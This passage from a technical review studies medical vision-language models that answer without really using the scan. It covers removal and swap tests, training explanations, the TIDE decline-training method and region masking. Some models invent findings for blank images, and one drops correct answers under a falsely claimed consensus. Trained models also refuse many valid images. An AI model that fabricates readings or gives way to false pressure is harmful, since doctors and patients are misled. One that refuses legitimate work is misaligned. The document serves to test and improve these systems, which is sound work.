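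The lower accuracies also partly reflect how the filter works, since it keeps only questions that all three models got wrong without the image. A model that tends to give the same answer with or without the image will often get them wrong again. This may be why GPT-5.1 scored only 15.4% on the filtered MicroVQA, below the 20% expected from random guessing.

Asadi and colleagues acknowledge that the filtered scores only allow comparison among the models used in the filtering, and that the filter may miss some compromised questions. They describe their account of what happens inside the models as a hypothesis, and they do not claim that models never use images or that all high scores are invalid.

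### Newer models

All of these models have since been replaced, and their successors are better at detecting that an image is missing, though the improvement was not steady. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes a test on questions about scientific charts with the charts removed. At first, GPT-5.2 Thinking seemed more likely than earlier models to invent an answer. OpenAI traced part of this to prompts with strict format rules, such as "output only an integer". The model followed the format rule instead of reporting that the chart was missing. Hospital software often needs answers in a fixed format, so the same failure could easily occur there.

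*Honesty & Hallucinations*, an unofficial summary of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, lists a score of 93.8% for handling missing context without inventing it. The best earlier Claude model scored 80.8%. Mythos Preview, released in 2026, still invented something in about one case in 16, and the test isn't specific to medical images.

In *Answers of vision-language models persist after lesions are erased from medical images*, Gurram, Challagulla and colleagues (2026) tested nine commercial models, including GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1 and a Gemini 4 model. When they replaced 183 medical images with a uniform grey rectangle, none of the models reported the finding they were asked about, and each asked for a better image. This is a big change from Phantom-0, but here the prompt explicitly offered the option of asking for a better image, and the models received a blank picture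 rather than no picture. A current model might do worse if a hospital's software did not offer that option.

The same models did much worse when only the lesion was missing. The researchers used software to erase lesions and fill the gaps with plausible tissue, and the models still reported 41.1% to 61.6% of the erased lesions. Some of those reports may have been correct, because two specialists between them judged that the finding was still present in 16 of 36 edited images. On the other 20, the models reported the finding 43.3% of the time. So a model that can detect a blank image may still report a finding that is absent from a real one.

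Other models still perform worse, even when the image is blank or missing. *Detect Before You Leap* found mirage rates of 57.3% to 75.0% across 14 models. In *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (2026), when the X-ray was missing, one model declined every question about whether a finding was present, while another kept 86% of its correct answers. In *OpenMedReason* (2026), three small commercial models kept about three quarters of their accuracy with a blank image.

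Models sometimes answer even when they notice that the image is blank. *Conviction Without Evidence* (2026) tested a model on 60 items from an Italian medical exam, with a blank placeholder instead of the image. The model pointed out the blank on 35 items but abstained on only four to six. When falsely told that there was a consensus for a different answer, it changed 94.4% of the answers it had given with the real image and 98.1% of those it had given with the blank, a difference too small to be reliable. Arguing with the model therefore wouldn't show a doctor whether it had used the scan.

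### An explanation from training

*Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* traces mirages to the way developers train these models. Each training example has an image $V$, a question $Q$ and the correct answer $A$, and the less probability the model gives to that answer, the larger its penalty. The average penalty, or loss, for a model with parameters $\theta$ is

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\big[-\log p_\theta(A\mid Q,V)\big].$$

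The paper compares two models. One uses the question and the image as well as possible. The other ignores the image and uses the question as well as possible. Proposition 1 gives the difference in their losses:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta_{\text{text}})-\mathcal{L}(\theta^*)=I(A;V\mid Q)=H(A\mid Q)-H(A\mid Q,V).$$

Here $H$ is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. $H(A\mid Q)$ is the uncertainty about the answer that remains once the question is known, and $H(A\mid Q,V)$ is what remains once the image is known too. The difference, $I(A;V\mid Q)$, is the conditional mutual information, which measures how much information about the answer the image adds to the question. If it is small, a model can ignore the image with only a small penalty.

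Consider the question about fluid around the lung, to which the correct answer is "yes" 90% of the time. The best model that ignores the image gives "yes" a probability of 0.9 every time. With logarithms in base 2, its penalty is 0.15 bits when the answer is "yes" and 3.32 bits when it is "no", so its average loss is

$$0.9\times 0.15+0.1\times 3.32\approx 0.47\text{ bits}.$$

If "yes" is the right answer to 90% of the questions, a model that ignores the film but has learned how common "yes" is has a loss of 0.47 bits per question. A model that knows nothing and gives each answer a probability of 0.5 has a loss of 1 bit, and a model that reads every film perfectly has a loss of zero. Learning that "yes" is common therefore reduces the loss by 0.53 bits, more than half of the possible improvement. Reading the film can reduce it by at most another 0.47 bits, and by less if some films are ambiguous.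 If "yes" were right 99% of the time, reading the film would reduce the loss by at most 0.08 bits.

The paper's grounding measure $G$, which is zero for a model that ignores the image, compares the model's answers across images. Write $P_v$ for the probabilities that the model gives to the possible answers when a question comes with image $v$. Then

$$G=\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{KL}(P_V\,\|\,P_{V'})\big].$$

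The calculation starts with a question and two images, $V$ and $V'$, drawn independently from those that might accompany the question. It runs the model on each image and measures how much the answer probabilities differ, using a standard measure such as the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. It then averages the result over many questions and pairs of images. For a yes-or-no question, a pair contributes about 2.5 bits if the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.9 for one image and 0.1 for the other, and nothing if it gives 0.9 for both.

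The paper uses the term "mirage solution" for a model with $G=0$ and a loss within a small margin of the minimum. A model that relies on the printed tag in the corner of the film would have a positive $G$, so a positive $G$ does not prove that a model is detecting signs of the disease.

Proposition 1 is mathematically sound, but it doesn't by itself show that models will ignore images. A gap of 0.47 bits is small, but a model trained to the lowest possible loss would still use the image. The paper therefore also argues that because developers usually start from a language model that already predicts text very well, the text pathway improves the answers early and leaves little training signal for the image pathway. This is plausible, but the proposition doesn't prove it.

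Across the paper's ten types of data, adding the image raised the accuracy of commercial models by between 1.2 and 77.3 percentage points. The account fits best where the gain is small.

### Inputs that training never includes

Proposition 2 concerns absent or wrong images. Ordinary training data pair every question with a suitable image, so the loss never depends on how the model responds to a blank image, a missing file or another patient's scan. Training therefore neither rewards nor penalises a model for declining to answer in those cases.

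The proposition then supposes that the model fills the gap by averaging over the images that usually accompany such a question:

$$P_\varnothing=\sum_v w(v)\,P_v\approx P_{v^\star}.$$

Here $P_\varnothing$ gives the model's answer probabilities with no image, the weight $w(v)$ is the probability of image $v$ given the question, based on the training data, and $v^\star$ is the most likely image. The model answers roughly as if it had received the most typical image for that question. Since people tend to publish and ask about images that show something notable, the typical image may well show a disease. That would explain the melanomas and heart attacks that Gemini-3-Pro invented.

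The statement about the loss is true by definition, but the idea that the model imagines a typical image is an assumption. *Mirage Probes*, which looked for signs of mirages in models' internal activations, suggests a similar mechanism (a spurious internal image) as well as bias from the text. Neither paper establishes which of the two is responsible.

There is better evidence that a model's response to an invalid image depends on whether its training included similar ones. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* retrained Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, on different mixtures of examples. A "mirage" here is an answer given as if the image supported the question. A "similar" wrong image is a different image of the same general type, and an "unrelated" one comes from another field.

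| Training examples added | Mirages on blank images | On similar wrong images | On unrelated images | Declined valid images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.4% | 37.2% | 24.6% | 1.6% |
| Valid images only | 100% | 93.6% | 95.6% | 0% |
| Valid and blank | 0% | 91.6% | 91.6% | 0% |
| Valid, with refusals of unanswerable questions | 91.2% | 72.0% | 68.8% | 0.4% |
| Valid, blank and both kinds of wrong image | 0% | 17.0% | 1.4% | 22.2% |

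Training on valid images alone made mirages almost universal. Adding blank images to the training data eliminated mirages on blank images but hardly affected those on wrong images. Teaching the model to refuse unanswerable questions about valid images did not help much either, so the improvement came from including invalid images with an instruction to decline.

Even without retraining, telling the original model to answer directly raised its overall mirage rate from 44.7% to 89.9%. Some of the increase after training on valid images may therefore come from learning to give short answers.

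### Training a model to decline

The paper's full remedy, called TIDE, has two stages. The first trains the connection between the image and language parts of the model to match each question with its correct image rather than with four incorrect ones. The second trains the language part on each question paired with the correct image, a blank, a similar wrong image and an unrelated image. The target output is the normal answer for the correct image and, for the other three, a statement that the model cannot answer.

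The researchers trained ten open models this way, some more than once with different random starting points, for 15 trained versions in all. The training set had 3,000 questions, each in four versions, on subjects ranging from chest X-rays to scanned documents. On 1,000 new questions, the models produced mirages for 45.0% to 88.2% of invalid images before training and 2.9% to 18.1% after. The judge tended to count more mirages than people did, so the true rates are probably lower both before and after training.

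The drawback was false abstention, or declining to answer about a valid image. These are the averages for the four trained versions of Qwen2.5-VL-7B.

| Image supplied | Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blank | Mirages | 73.9% | 0.4% |
| Unrelated image | Mirages | 23.7% | 3.5% |
| Similar wrong image | Mirages | 37.5% | 24.4% |
| Correct image | False abstentions | 2.6% | 14.8% |

The false abstention rate ranged from 3.5% to 25.0% across the four versions, which differed only in their random starting point. One version of another model, InternVL3-8B, declined to answer for 44.3% of valid images, and its accuracy fell from 52.9% to 35.9%. Developers can adjust the balance between false abstentions and mirages after training by making the first word of a refusal less likely. In one version, this reduced false abstention from 29.2% to 10.0%, with a mirage rate of 10.3%.

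Whether training is worthwhile depends on how often images go missing. Suppose a hospital sends 10,000 requests and ten have a blank image. At the average rates in the table, training would prevent about seven mirages and cause about 1,200 extra refusals of valid images. A simple check for blank files would prevent the same seven mirages with almost no downside. If the ten requests instead had another patient's chest X-ray, which such a check cannot catch, training would prevent only one or two mirages. Training therefore helps least with the error that is hardest to detect by other means. Wrong images from the same field were the main remaining problem in all 15 versions, and radiographs were among the worst.

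TIDE also seems to teach models when to decline more than how to read an image. Accuracy on valid images rose in some versions and fell in others, and scores did not clearly improve on HallusionBench, a separate benchmark that tests whether answers depend on the picture. Larger models have fewer mirages even without special training, but size alone did not eliminate them. In the Qwen2.5-VL family, the rate fell from 45.0% at 7 billion parameters to 28.1% at 72 billion.

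### When the text outweighs the scan

A model that declines to answer whenever the image is blank can still ignore a valid image if the accompanying text suggests an answer. Restrepo, Ktena and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Medical Context Distorts Decisions in Clinical Vision Language Models* with 1,000 chest X-rays from the public MIMIC-CXR collection. Half were normal, and the others each showed only one of five conditions, such as an enlarged heart or fluid around the lung. They gave eight models each X-ray with text from the patient's record and asked whether the X-ray was abnormal.

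The researchers then made the text and the X-ray conflict. In the text swap, they kept the X-ray but replaced the text with that of a patient with the opposite diagnosis. The correct answer still matched the X-ray. In the image swap, they kept the text and replaced the X-ray with one of the opposite class, but still scored answers against the original diagnosis. A high score in the image swap is therefore a bad sign, because it means the model followed the text and ignored the new X-ray. They also tested the models with the text alone and with the X-ray alone.

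| Model | Both, matching | Text only | Image only | Text swapped | Image swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 83% | 83% | 67% | 18% | 82% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 83% | 83% | 68% | 17% | 82% |
| Qwen2-VL | 81% | 80% | 50% | 20% | 80% |
| LLaVA 1.5 | 78% | 78% | 50% | 20% | 78% |

These results are almost exactly what we would expect from models that ignore the X-ray. GPT-5 gets 83% right from the text alone. If it relied entirely on the text, it should be right 17% of the time when the text is swapped for text with the opposite diagnosis, and it was right 18% of the time. MedGemma, a model adapted for medicine, scored 81% on text alone and 28% after the swap, compared with an expected 19%, so the X-ray had some influence.

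The accuracies imply that swapping the text turned at least 65 of every 83 correct GPT-5 answers, or 78%, into errors. The paper reports lower reversal rates, 31% to 66% across the models, but these are lower than its definition and accuracies allow and look closer to shares of all cases than of correct answers. Swapping the image reversed far fewer answers, between 2% and 15.5%.

Poor X-ray reading explains the models' preference for text more simply than irrationality does. If GPT-5's text-based answer is right 83% of the time and its image-based answer 67% of the time, and their errors are independent, then the text-based answer is right in about 71% of the cases where the two disagree. A sensible reader with those abilities would usually follow the text. The problems are the low image-only accuracy and the yes-or-no format, which gave the models no way to report the conflict.

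The paper describes the text in one place as the reason for the examination and the patient's history, and in another as a report of the radiological findings. If the text included the findings, a model could copy a radiologist's conclusion, which would usually be reasonable. The test would then show how a model handles a report attached to the wrong X-ray, a real danger but a less common one than misleading history.

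The training account helps explain the result. If we treat the patient's text as part of the question $Q$ and that text already gives the answer, the image adds very little information, so a model loses almost nothing by ignoring it. In the table, adding the X-ray to the text did not improve GPT-5's accuracy, which fits this explanation. Mismatched text and images are presumably also rare in ordinary training data, so a model would have little opportunity to learn how to handle them.

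Telling the models to prioritize the image over the text made no meaningful difference. This result is useful because adding a line to the prompt is the easiest fix a hospital could try. Restrepo and colleagues tested only chest X-rays and questions with two possible answers, and GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro now have successors that may read X-rays better.

A further experiment added up to five invented earlier reports, such as a brain MRI or a knee X-ray, written to suggest the opposite of the current diagnosis. One of the five was an earlier chest X-ray, so not all of them were irrelevant. Accuracy fell from 79% to 66% for LLaVA 1.5 and from 85% to 71% for MedGemma 1.5, but only from 86% to 84% for GPT-5 and from 86% to 85% for Gemini 3 Pro. The stronger models were good at ignoring old reports about other parts of the body, but they almost always followed the current text when it was wrong.

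## Removing or swapping the whole input

A removal or swap test changes only the image between runs, so any change in the answers should come from the image. This inference holds only if everything else stays fixed, and some published results depend heavily on a detail of the prompt or the scoring.

### The protocol

A tester can run it in five steps:

1. Choose cases with known answers. For each question, include about as many images for which the answer is "yes" as images for which it is "no".
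2. Fix one prompt, ideally the one the product uses, and don't mention that an image may be missing.
3. Run every case with each of the five inputs in the table below.
4. Repeat the runs to find out how much the answers vary on their own.
5. Sort every reply into right, wrong or abstained, using a rule written down in advance.

| Input | Correct response | What the condition isolates |
|---|---|---|
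| The patient's own image | The right answer | Ordinary accuracy, and how often the system declines a valid image |
| No image | Abstain | What the system can get from the text alone |
| A blank image | Abstain | Whether the system notices that a file has no content |
| Another patient's image of the same kind | The right answer for the new image | Whether the answer follows what the image shows |
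| An unrelated image, such as a photograph of a cat | Abstain | Whether the system recognises the wrong type of image |

The second row does not apply to image-only devices.

Replacing an image with a blank one and leaving it out entirely are different tests. In *Do Medical Vision Language Models Actually See?*, Zafar, Krishna Murali and colleagues (2026) ran both on 400 questions from four medical benchmarks, with identical prompts and with settings that removed most of the randomness. The table shows accuracy for an open model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, and for a version that other developers had trained further by rewarding correct answers to medical image questions.

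| Model | Real image | Blank image | No image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 56.5% | 43.5% | 34.5% |
| With further training | 58.8% | 46.3% | 54.8% |

Both models score about 13 points higher with the real image than with a blank one, which suggests that the training made no difference. But when the comparison is with no image, the real image adds 22 points for the original model and only 4 for the trained one. This may be because the original model declines to answer more often when it gets no image, which this scoring would count as wrong.

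Prompt wording can also affect the results. In *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, the medical model LLaVA-Med-7B answered "yes" to every question when the prompt asked for a single word. A shorter prompt without that instruction produced mostly empty replies. In the remaining replies, the scoring program found a few answers, all "no", taken from sentences such as "The chest No. is a reference number".

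Repeated runs matter less when the tester can switch off the randomness in a model's word choice. The same paper happened to include 88 pairs of film and finding that each model answered at least twice with identical input. Most models never gave conflicting answers, and the least consistent model did so on four of the 88 pairs. A product that runs with the randomness on will need more repeats.

A removal test should report abstentions separately from other replies. *PSF-Med* (Sadanandan and Behzadan, 2026) excluded the 3.2% to 8.7% of replies that its program could not read as "yes" or "no", including refusals and replies such as "cannot determine". That is defensible in a paper that mainly studied whether models contradict themselves when a question is rephrased, but in a removal test it would discard the correct responses. Counting abstentions as errors is no better, because a model that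 sensibly declines to answer would then score worse than one that guesses.

Swapping in another patient's image of the same kind creates the hardest condition for a system to handle. A different patient's chest X-ray is neither blank nor obviously the wrong type of image, and usually nothing in it shows whose it is. The system can answer correctly only by reading the new X-ray.

Swapping the input is the hardest condition to set up, because the tester has to know the right answer for the replacement. Zafar and colleagues report that swapping in a very similar image lowered models' accuracy by at most 6.5 points on medical benchmarks, compared with 48 to 61 points on general ones. For training, they picked similar images whose recorded answer was different, but that answer may have belonged to a different question. If they chose the test images in the same way, the right answer to the original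 question may often have stayed the same, and a model would have been correct not to change its answer. The medical figure is therefore weak evidence that models ignore the image.

### What the measures capture

Suppose a model answers 86% of a set of yes-or-no questions correctly with the image and 78% without it, and guessing would get 50%. Its mirage score is 0.78 / 0.86, or 0.91, and its image gain is 0.08. The model beats guessing by 0.36 with the image and by 0.28 without it, so it keeps about 78% of its advantage over guessing when the image is removed. The mirage score suggests that the image supplies only 9% of the model's ability because it includes the 0.50 from guessing in both figures.

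The table applies both measures to some invented models. "Balanced" means that half the correct answers are "yes".

| Model and question set | With image | Without image | Mirage score | Image gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The example above | 0.86 | 0.78 | 0.91 | 0.08 |
| Hardly better than guessing, balanced | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.91 | 0.05 |
| Always says "yes", balanced | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Always says "yes", 90% "yes" | 0.90 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0 |
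| Reads perfectly, says "yes" if there is no image, balanced | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Reads perfectly, says "yes" if there is no image, 90% "yes" | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.10 |

A model that always answers "yes" gets a mirage score of 1.00 on any set of questions. On the balanced set, this model has no ability to lose when the image is removed, so its score is not evidence that the text gives the answers away. A model that reads every film perfectly can have a mirage score of 0.50 or 0.90 depending only on how many of the answers are "yes", and its image gain can fall from 0.50 to 0.10 for the same reason. Neither measure means much unless the tester also publishes both accuracies and the share of each answer.

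Image gain is also a net figure. A gain of eight points on 1,000 cases could mean that the image corrected 80 answers and spoiled none, or that it corrected 200 and spoiled 120. Zafar and colleagues define a separate measure for the corrected answers, but their reported values equal the net gain for all four models. This is possible only if removing the image never turned a wrong answer into a right one. Cutting up the image and rearranging the pieces did so for 6% to 16.5% of questions, so Zafar and colleagues probably reported the net figure by mistake.

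The share of answers that change after a swap seems more direct, but it depends on which images the tester swaps. If a finding is present in a share $p$ of films, two films chosen at random have different correct answers with probability

$$2p(1-p).$$

A perfect reader would change its answer in 50% of random swaps for a finding present in half the films, but in only 18% for a finding present in 10% of them. Sadanandan and Behzadan found that MedGemma-27B changed 19.6% of its answers when they substituted a random patient's X-ray, and they take this as a sign that it relies on the text. It is hard to say whether 19.6% is low without knowing how common the findings were. Comparing it with the smaller MedGemma-4B on the same questions is more useful. The smaller model changed 30.8% of its answers, and it also changed more answers than the 27B model when the film was blank.

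*Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* gets around this problem by using two swaps for every question. One replaces the film with another patient's film that has the same correct answer, and the other uses a film with the opposite correct answer. Among the questions that the model originally got right, let $k$ be the share of answers it keeps after the same-answer swap and $c$ the share it changes after the opposite-answer swap. The swap score is

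$$S=k+c-1.$$

A perfect reader has $k=1$ and $c=1$, so $S=1$. A model that always answers "yes" never changes its answer, so $k=1$, $c=0$ and $S=0$. A model that answers "yes" or "no" with equal probability has $k=c=0.5$, which also gives $S=0$. Each question contributes one replacement film with the finding and one without, so $S$ equals sensitivity plus specificity minus 1 on the replacement films. Unlike the mirage score, $S$ can't be inflated by a question set whose answers are mostly "yes".

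### Exam questions without their images

In *The Illusion of Readiness*, Gu, Fu and colleagues (2025) removed the images from multiple-choice questions published by the *New England Journal of Medicine* (NEJM) and *JAMA*. Each question has a short case description and at least one image. These are the accuracies for four of the six models, which date from 2025 or earlier.

| Model | NEJM, with image | NEJM, without | JAMA, with image | JAMA, without |
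|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 80.9% | 67.6% | 86.6% | 82.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80.0% | 65.0% | 84.8% | 74.9% |
| o3 | 80.9% | 67.0% | 84.8% | 82.7% |
| GPT-4o | 66.9% | 37.3% | 69.9% | 68.9% |

GPT-4o lost 30 points on one set and one point on the other, the JAMA questions. The model was the same, so the difference must come from the questions. Clinicians who rated the benchmarks for the paper judged that most of the JAMA questions could be answered from the text, which is consistent with the small drop.

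The researchers then selected 175 NEJM questions that clinicians agreed could not be answered without the image. Each had five options, so guessing would score 20%. GPT-5 scored 66.3% with the image and 37.7% without it. Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3 also scored about 37% without it. GPT-4o had the lowest accuracy of the five models, 3.4% (six of 175), because it usually refused to answer, which was the most appropriate behaviour among them.

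GPT-5 got 37.7% on these questions without the image, though clinicians couldn't answer them from the text, and a further experiment strongly suggests that it was using clues in the original set of options. When Gu and colleagues replaced all four wrong options with options from other questions, GPT-5's accuracy without the image fell to 20.0%, exactly the level of guessing. With the image it rose to 90.9%, presumably because the new options were easy to rule out. Many of the questions contain little more than "What is the diagnosis?", and a model trained on them might recognise them by their options. The right option may also tend to stand out from the wrong ones written to go with it.

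In the last relevant experiment, the researchers replaced the image in each of 40 questions with one that fitted a wrong option, making that option the right answer. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 83.3% to 51.7% after the swap, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's fell from 80.8% to 47.5%. (Three of these percentages are not whole numbers of questions out of 40, but all four would fit an average of three runs.) Gu and colleagues interpret the fall as a sign that the models rely on learned pairings of images and answers.

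GPT-5 scored 51.7%, so it must often have followed the new image. If it had ignored the new images and kept its old answers, it would have been wrong on every question it previously got right and could have scored at most 17%. Its score may have fallen because it had memorised some of the original pairings or because, as the researchers acknowledge, the new images were harder to read. Counting the replies that kept the old answer would help to separate these explanations, but the paper's results include only overall accuracy.

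### Swapping chest X-rays

The chest X-ray study that introduced the swap score used 2,548 yes-or-no questions. Of these, 1,852 asked whether a finding was present, and the rest asked whether a sentence from a report described the film correctly. The researchers tested five vision-language models, two language models that received only the question, and a simple classifier that received only the image. This table leaves out the weaker text-only model, and its swap columns cover only the questions about findings.

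| System | Accuracy | Answers kept, same-answer swap | Answers changed, opposite-answer swap | Swap score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image-only classifier | 72.2% (findings only) | 82.3% | 59.5% | 0.42 |
| Gemma-4-26B | 68.8% | 77.7% | 53.6% | 0.31 |
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 58.2% | 76.1% | 53.5% | 0.30 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 65.0% | 74.3% | 48.4% | 0.23 |
| Mistral-Small-4-119B | 46.6% | 86.4% | 15.0% | 0.01 |
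| LLaVA-Med-7B | 47.9% | 100% | 0% | 0 |
| MedGemma-27B, text only | 55.3% | 100% | 0% | 0 |

Two of the vision-language models did worse than a model with no access to the films. LLaVA-Med-7B answered "yes" to every question. Mistral-Small-4-119B changed some answers, but about as often when the correct answer stayed the same as when it reversed, so the changes carried no information about the finding.

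The mix of correct answers in a test can inflate a model's score, as it did for the text-only model, which said "yes" to 92.6% of the questions about findings. On a block of 452 questions where the finding was always present, it scored 91.8% and beat Gemma-4-26B by 4.5 points on the questions both answered. On a block of 1,400 questions with a more even mix, it scored 46.4%, which is worse than saying "no" every time.

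The four systems at the top of the table clearly use the film, but when it was swapped for one with the opposite answer, they still gave the old answer, now wrong, about half the time. Two radiologists scored 86% and 82% on a separate balanced set of 200 films. If they did equally well on replacement films, their swap scores would be about 0.72 and 0.64. This comparison is rough because the radiologists read different cases and never took the swap test.

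Averages hide large differences between diseases. On pneumonia and consolidation (lung tissue filled with fluid or other material), the four systems changed 67% to 92% of their answers after an opposite-answer swap. On atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung, three of the four changed only 2% to 6%. Atelectasis can be subtle, and the reference answers came from a program that reads radiology reports, so some of them may be wrong. Even so, a buyer who wanted to detect atelectasis would learn little from an overall swap score of 0.31.

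The study classified the systems in the same way on 1,380 questions from a second hospital's films. It included no closed commercial models, but the method doesn't require access to a model's internals, so anyone who can send images to a product and read its answers can run the swaps with a few thousand extra queries.

The researchers also replaced every film with random noise or a photograph of a cat. Whenever the three vision-language models that use the film answered a question about a finding, they answered "no." Their accuracy was therefore the share of those questions for which "no" was correct. The image-only classifier, a research model that cannot decline to answer, reported the finding 84% of the time when given the cat photograph.

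### The "normal" report as a baseline

Software that writes whole reports has no single answer to change, so a tester needs a different comparison. One option is an image-blind baseline, a response fixed in advance without looking at any image. In *RadMatch*, Corbière, Machado and colleagues (2026) submitted the same standard report, which describes everything as normal, for every patient. Their software breaks each report into individual findings, compares them with the radiologist's report, and counts the clinically significant errors, which are important findings the report missed and abnormal findings it added without support.

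The normal report lists no disease, so nearly all its errors are omissions. A model does better only if it correctly reports more significant findings than it makes up. On chest X-rays from the MIMIC-CXR collection, the normal report had 2.53 significant errors per patient and the best model had 2.08. Across three X-ray collections, only six of 30 results were significantly better than the normal report. On CT, 38 of 41 results were significantly worse than the normal report, by as many as 3.2 errors per patient.

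A model can lose to the normal report because it ignores the scan or because it uses the scan but misreads it. How often a model makes a particular statement helps distinguish the two. CT-CHAT reported atelectasis in 57% of the scans where the radiologist had mentioned it and 49% of those where the radiologist had not, a difference of only eight points. NV-Reason-CT, one of the two models that beat the normal report, reported it in 47% and 11%. Misreading the scan does not easily explain the results of another model, Merlin, which mentioned a hysterectomy in 84% of patients in one collection, including 86% of those whose radiologist had described a prostate.

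The error counts are less certain. A correct finding counts as an error if the radiologist left it out of the report. Radiologists also checked 100 errors that the software had called significant and agreed with 75. These problems would have to be large to change the result for most of the CT models, but a model that scores only slightly worse than the normal report may not really be worse.

Liu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Entity-Informed Token Weights for Local Vision–Language Pretraining in Chest X-rays*, gave ten report-writing models a blank radiograph. In the published example, five models invented abnormal findings and five, including the team's own model, CheXLoc, wrote normal reports. Liu and colleagues consider a normal report reasonable because a blank image provides no evidence of disease, although ideally the model would ask for a valid film.

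A blank input is no more evidence of health than of disease, and a false "normal" may be more dangerous than an invented finding. Suppose 100 films fail to upload and ten of those patients have a serious finding. A model that writes 100 normal reports will be right about 90 patients by luck and wrong about the ten who most need attention. An invented tumour would at least give a doctor a reason to open the film, whereas a normal report looks like most of the others the doctor reads that day.

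Automatic scoring may not reveal that a model's reports were written from blank images. Liu and colleagues measure report quality with a score called 1/RadCliQ, where higher is better. CheXLoc scored 1.226 with real films and 0.434 less with blanks, or about 0.79. That is still higher than the 0.694 the paper lists for another model, MAIRA-2, with real films. The likely reason is that the score is partly based on shared wording, and the standard phrases of a normal report appear in most reports. The error count in RadMatch gives a more sensible result, with 2.28 errors for MAIRA-2 and 2.53 for the normal report on the same collection.

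### When accuracy without the image is high

A high score without the image may reflect the benchmark more than the model. In *MedProb*, Nourbakhsh, Yang and Rios (2026) tested this on two common sets of medical questions, SLAKE and VQA-RAD. They left two vision-language models unchanged and trained a simple classifier to predict the right option from each model's internal activity. With the real images, the classifier was right 75% to 84% of the time. When they retrained it with every image blank, it was right 67% to 68% of the time, and with mismatched images, 66% to 69%.

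Most of these questions had only two options, so guessing would get about half of them right. The retrained classifier never had a useful image, so its accuracy above that level must come from the wording or from one answer being more common than the other. This is a defect in the questions, and it would remain even if a model read scans perfectly.

The model that scores 0.86 with the image and 0.78 without it might rely on the image whenever there is one and use the text only when there isn't. It might also rely mainly on the text all the time. Removing the image gives the same two scores in either case. An opposite-answer swap distinguishes them, because a model that relies on the image changes its answer, while one that relies on the text usually keeps it. In experiments by Restrepo and colleagues, models showed the second pattern, following the patient's record over the X-ray.

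### When accuracy without the image is low

A model whose accuracy collapses without the image may still be using the image improperly. The tag reader from the start of the report, for example, depends on the film, but only for the lettering in the corner.

Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber made a more general version of this argument about language benchmarks in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (2019). A partial-input baseline is a model that receives only part of the input, such as the question without the image. If it does well, that part contains a shortcut, but there may still be a shortcut that requires both parts even if it does badly.

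For example, a set might contain films from two hospitals, each with its own lettering, and questions worded in two ways. The way the set was assembled might have accidentally linked both the hospital and the wording to the answer.

| | Films from hospital A | Films from hospital B |
|---|---|---|
| "Is there fluid around the lung?" | Always "yes" | Always "no" |
| "Is fluid present around the lung?" | Always "no" | Always "yes" |

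If the four combinations are equally common, a model that uses only the wording or only the lettering scores 50%. A model that combines them scores 100% without using the lungs. In a removal test, its image gain is 50 points, the same as that of a perfect reader that guesses when the image is missing.

A swap test can catch this model only if the replacement film has the opposite correct answer and comes from the same hospital. The lettering then stays the same and so does the model's answer, which is now wrong. In this set, the tester would have to borrow a film that originally came with the other wording. If the tester always uses opposite-answer films from the other hospital, the lettering changes along with the correct answer and the model looks perfect. Replacement films should therefore match the original in hospital, machine and view as far as possible.

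The chest X-ray study matched its replacements only on whether the finding was present. On the 680 questions where both replacements happened to have the same view as the original, the four systems that use the film had swap scores of 0.16 to 0.34, compared with 0.23 to 0.42 overall. The systems were probably responding in part to the view, or to something that goes with it, such as how ill the patient was.

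A model can also learn to reject obviously invalid images without getting any better at reading valid ones. Training on blanks alone had this effect in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*. Gemma-4-26B showed a similar pattern in the chest X-ray study. It declined every question about findings when there was no image, so it would have scored perfectly if that were the only test. But it declined 86% of them when the image was a cat and 45% when it was random noise. When the image was another patient's X-ray with the opposite answer, it did not change 46% of its previously correct answers.

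## Hiding part of the image

Removing the whole image reveals little about an image-only device. If the device receives the same black rectangle for every patient, it gives every patient the same score, so its AUC is 0.5 whether it normally uses the lungs or the lettering in the corner. Bissoto, Fornaciali and colleagues (2019), in *(De)Constructing Bias on Skin Lesion Datasets*, got exactly this result when they trained and tested a skin cancer classifier on all-black images. Testing which part of the image the device needs is more useful.

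### The procedure

Region masking uses the same patients throughout and takes five steps:

1. Outline the anatomy where the disease would appear. Radiologists can draw the outlines, or software can produce them if somebody checks their quality.
2. Run the device on the untouched images.
3. Run it with the outlined region blacked out.
4. Run it with everything except that region blacked out.
5. Run it with a sham mask, which has the same shape and size but covers a part of the image that should not matter.

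The tester then compares the AUCs. Images of healthy patients need masks too, because a black patch that appeared only over tumours would reveal the diagnosis.

A sound device should rely mostly on the outlined region, so a sham mask should barely change its AUC. Hiding the region should lower the AUC substantially, but not always to 0.5, because the surrounding anatomy can contain real evidence of disease. For example, an enlarged heart is still visible when a mask covers only the lungs. Fluid around the lung collects in recesses at its base, which a tight outline can miss. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, extended their chest outlines downwards for this reason.

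The tester therefore needs an estimate of how well a device could legitimately do without the region. *Mask of Truth* provides two for chest X-rays. A simple classifier that received only the patient's birth year, sex and the X-ray view had AUCs from 0.60 for pneumonia to 0.77 for an enlarged heart. A radiology resident read X-rays with the lungs hidden and found only two of the 35 conditions present, one of them an enlarged heart. The second estimate comes from one reader and a small sample, but a device that does much better than both is probably using something other than the disease.

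### What sham masks add

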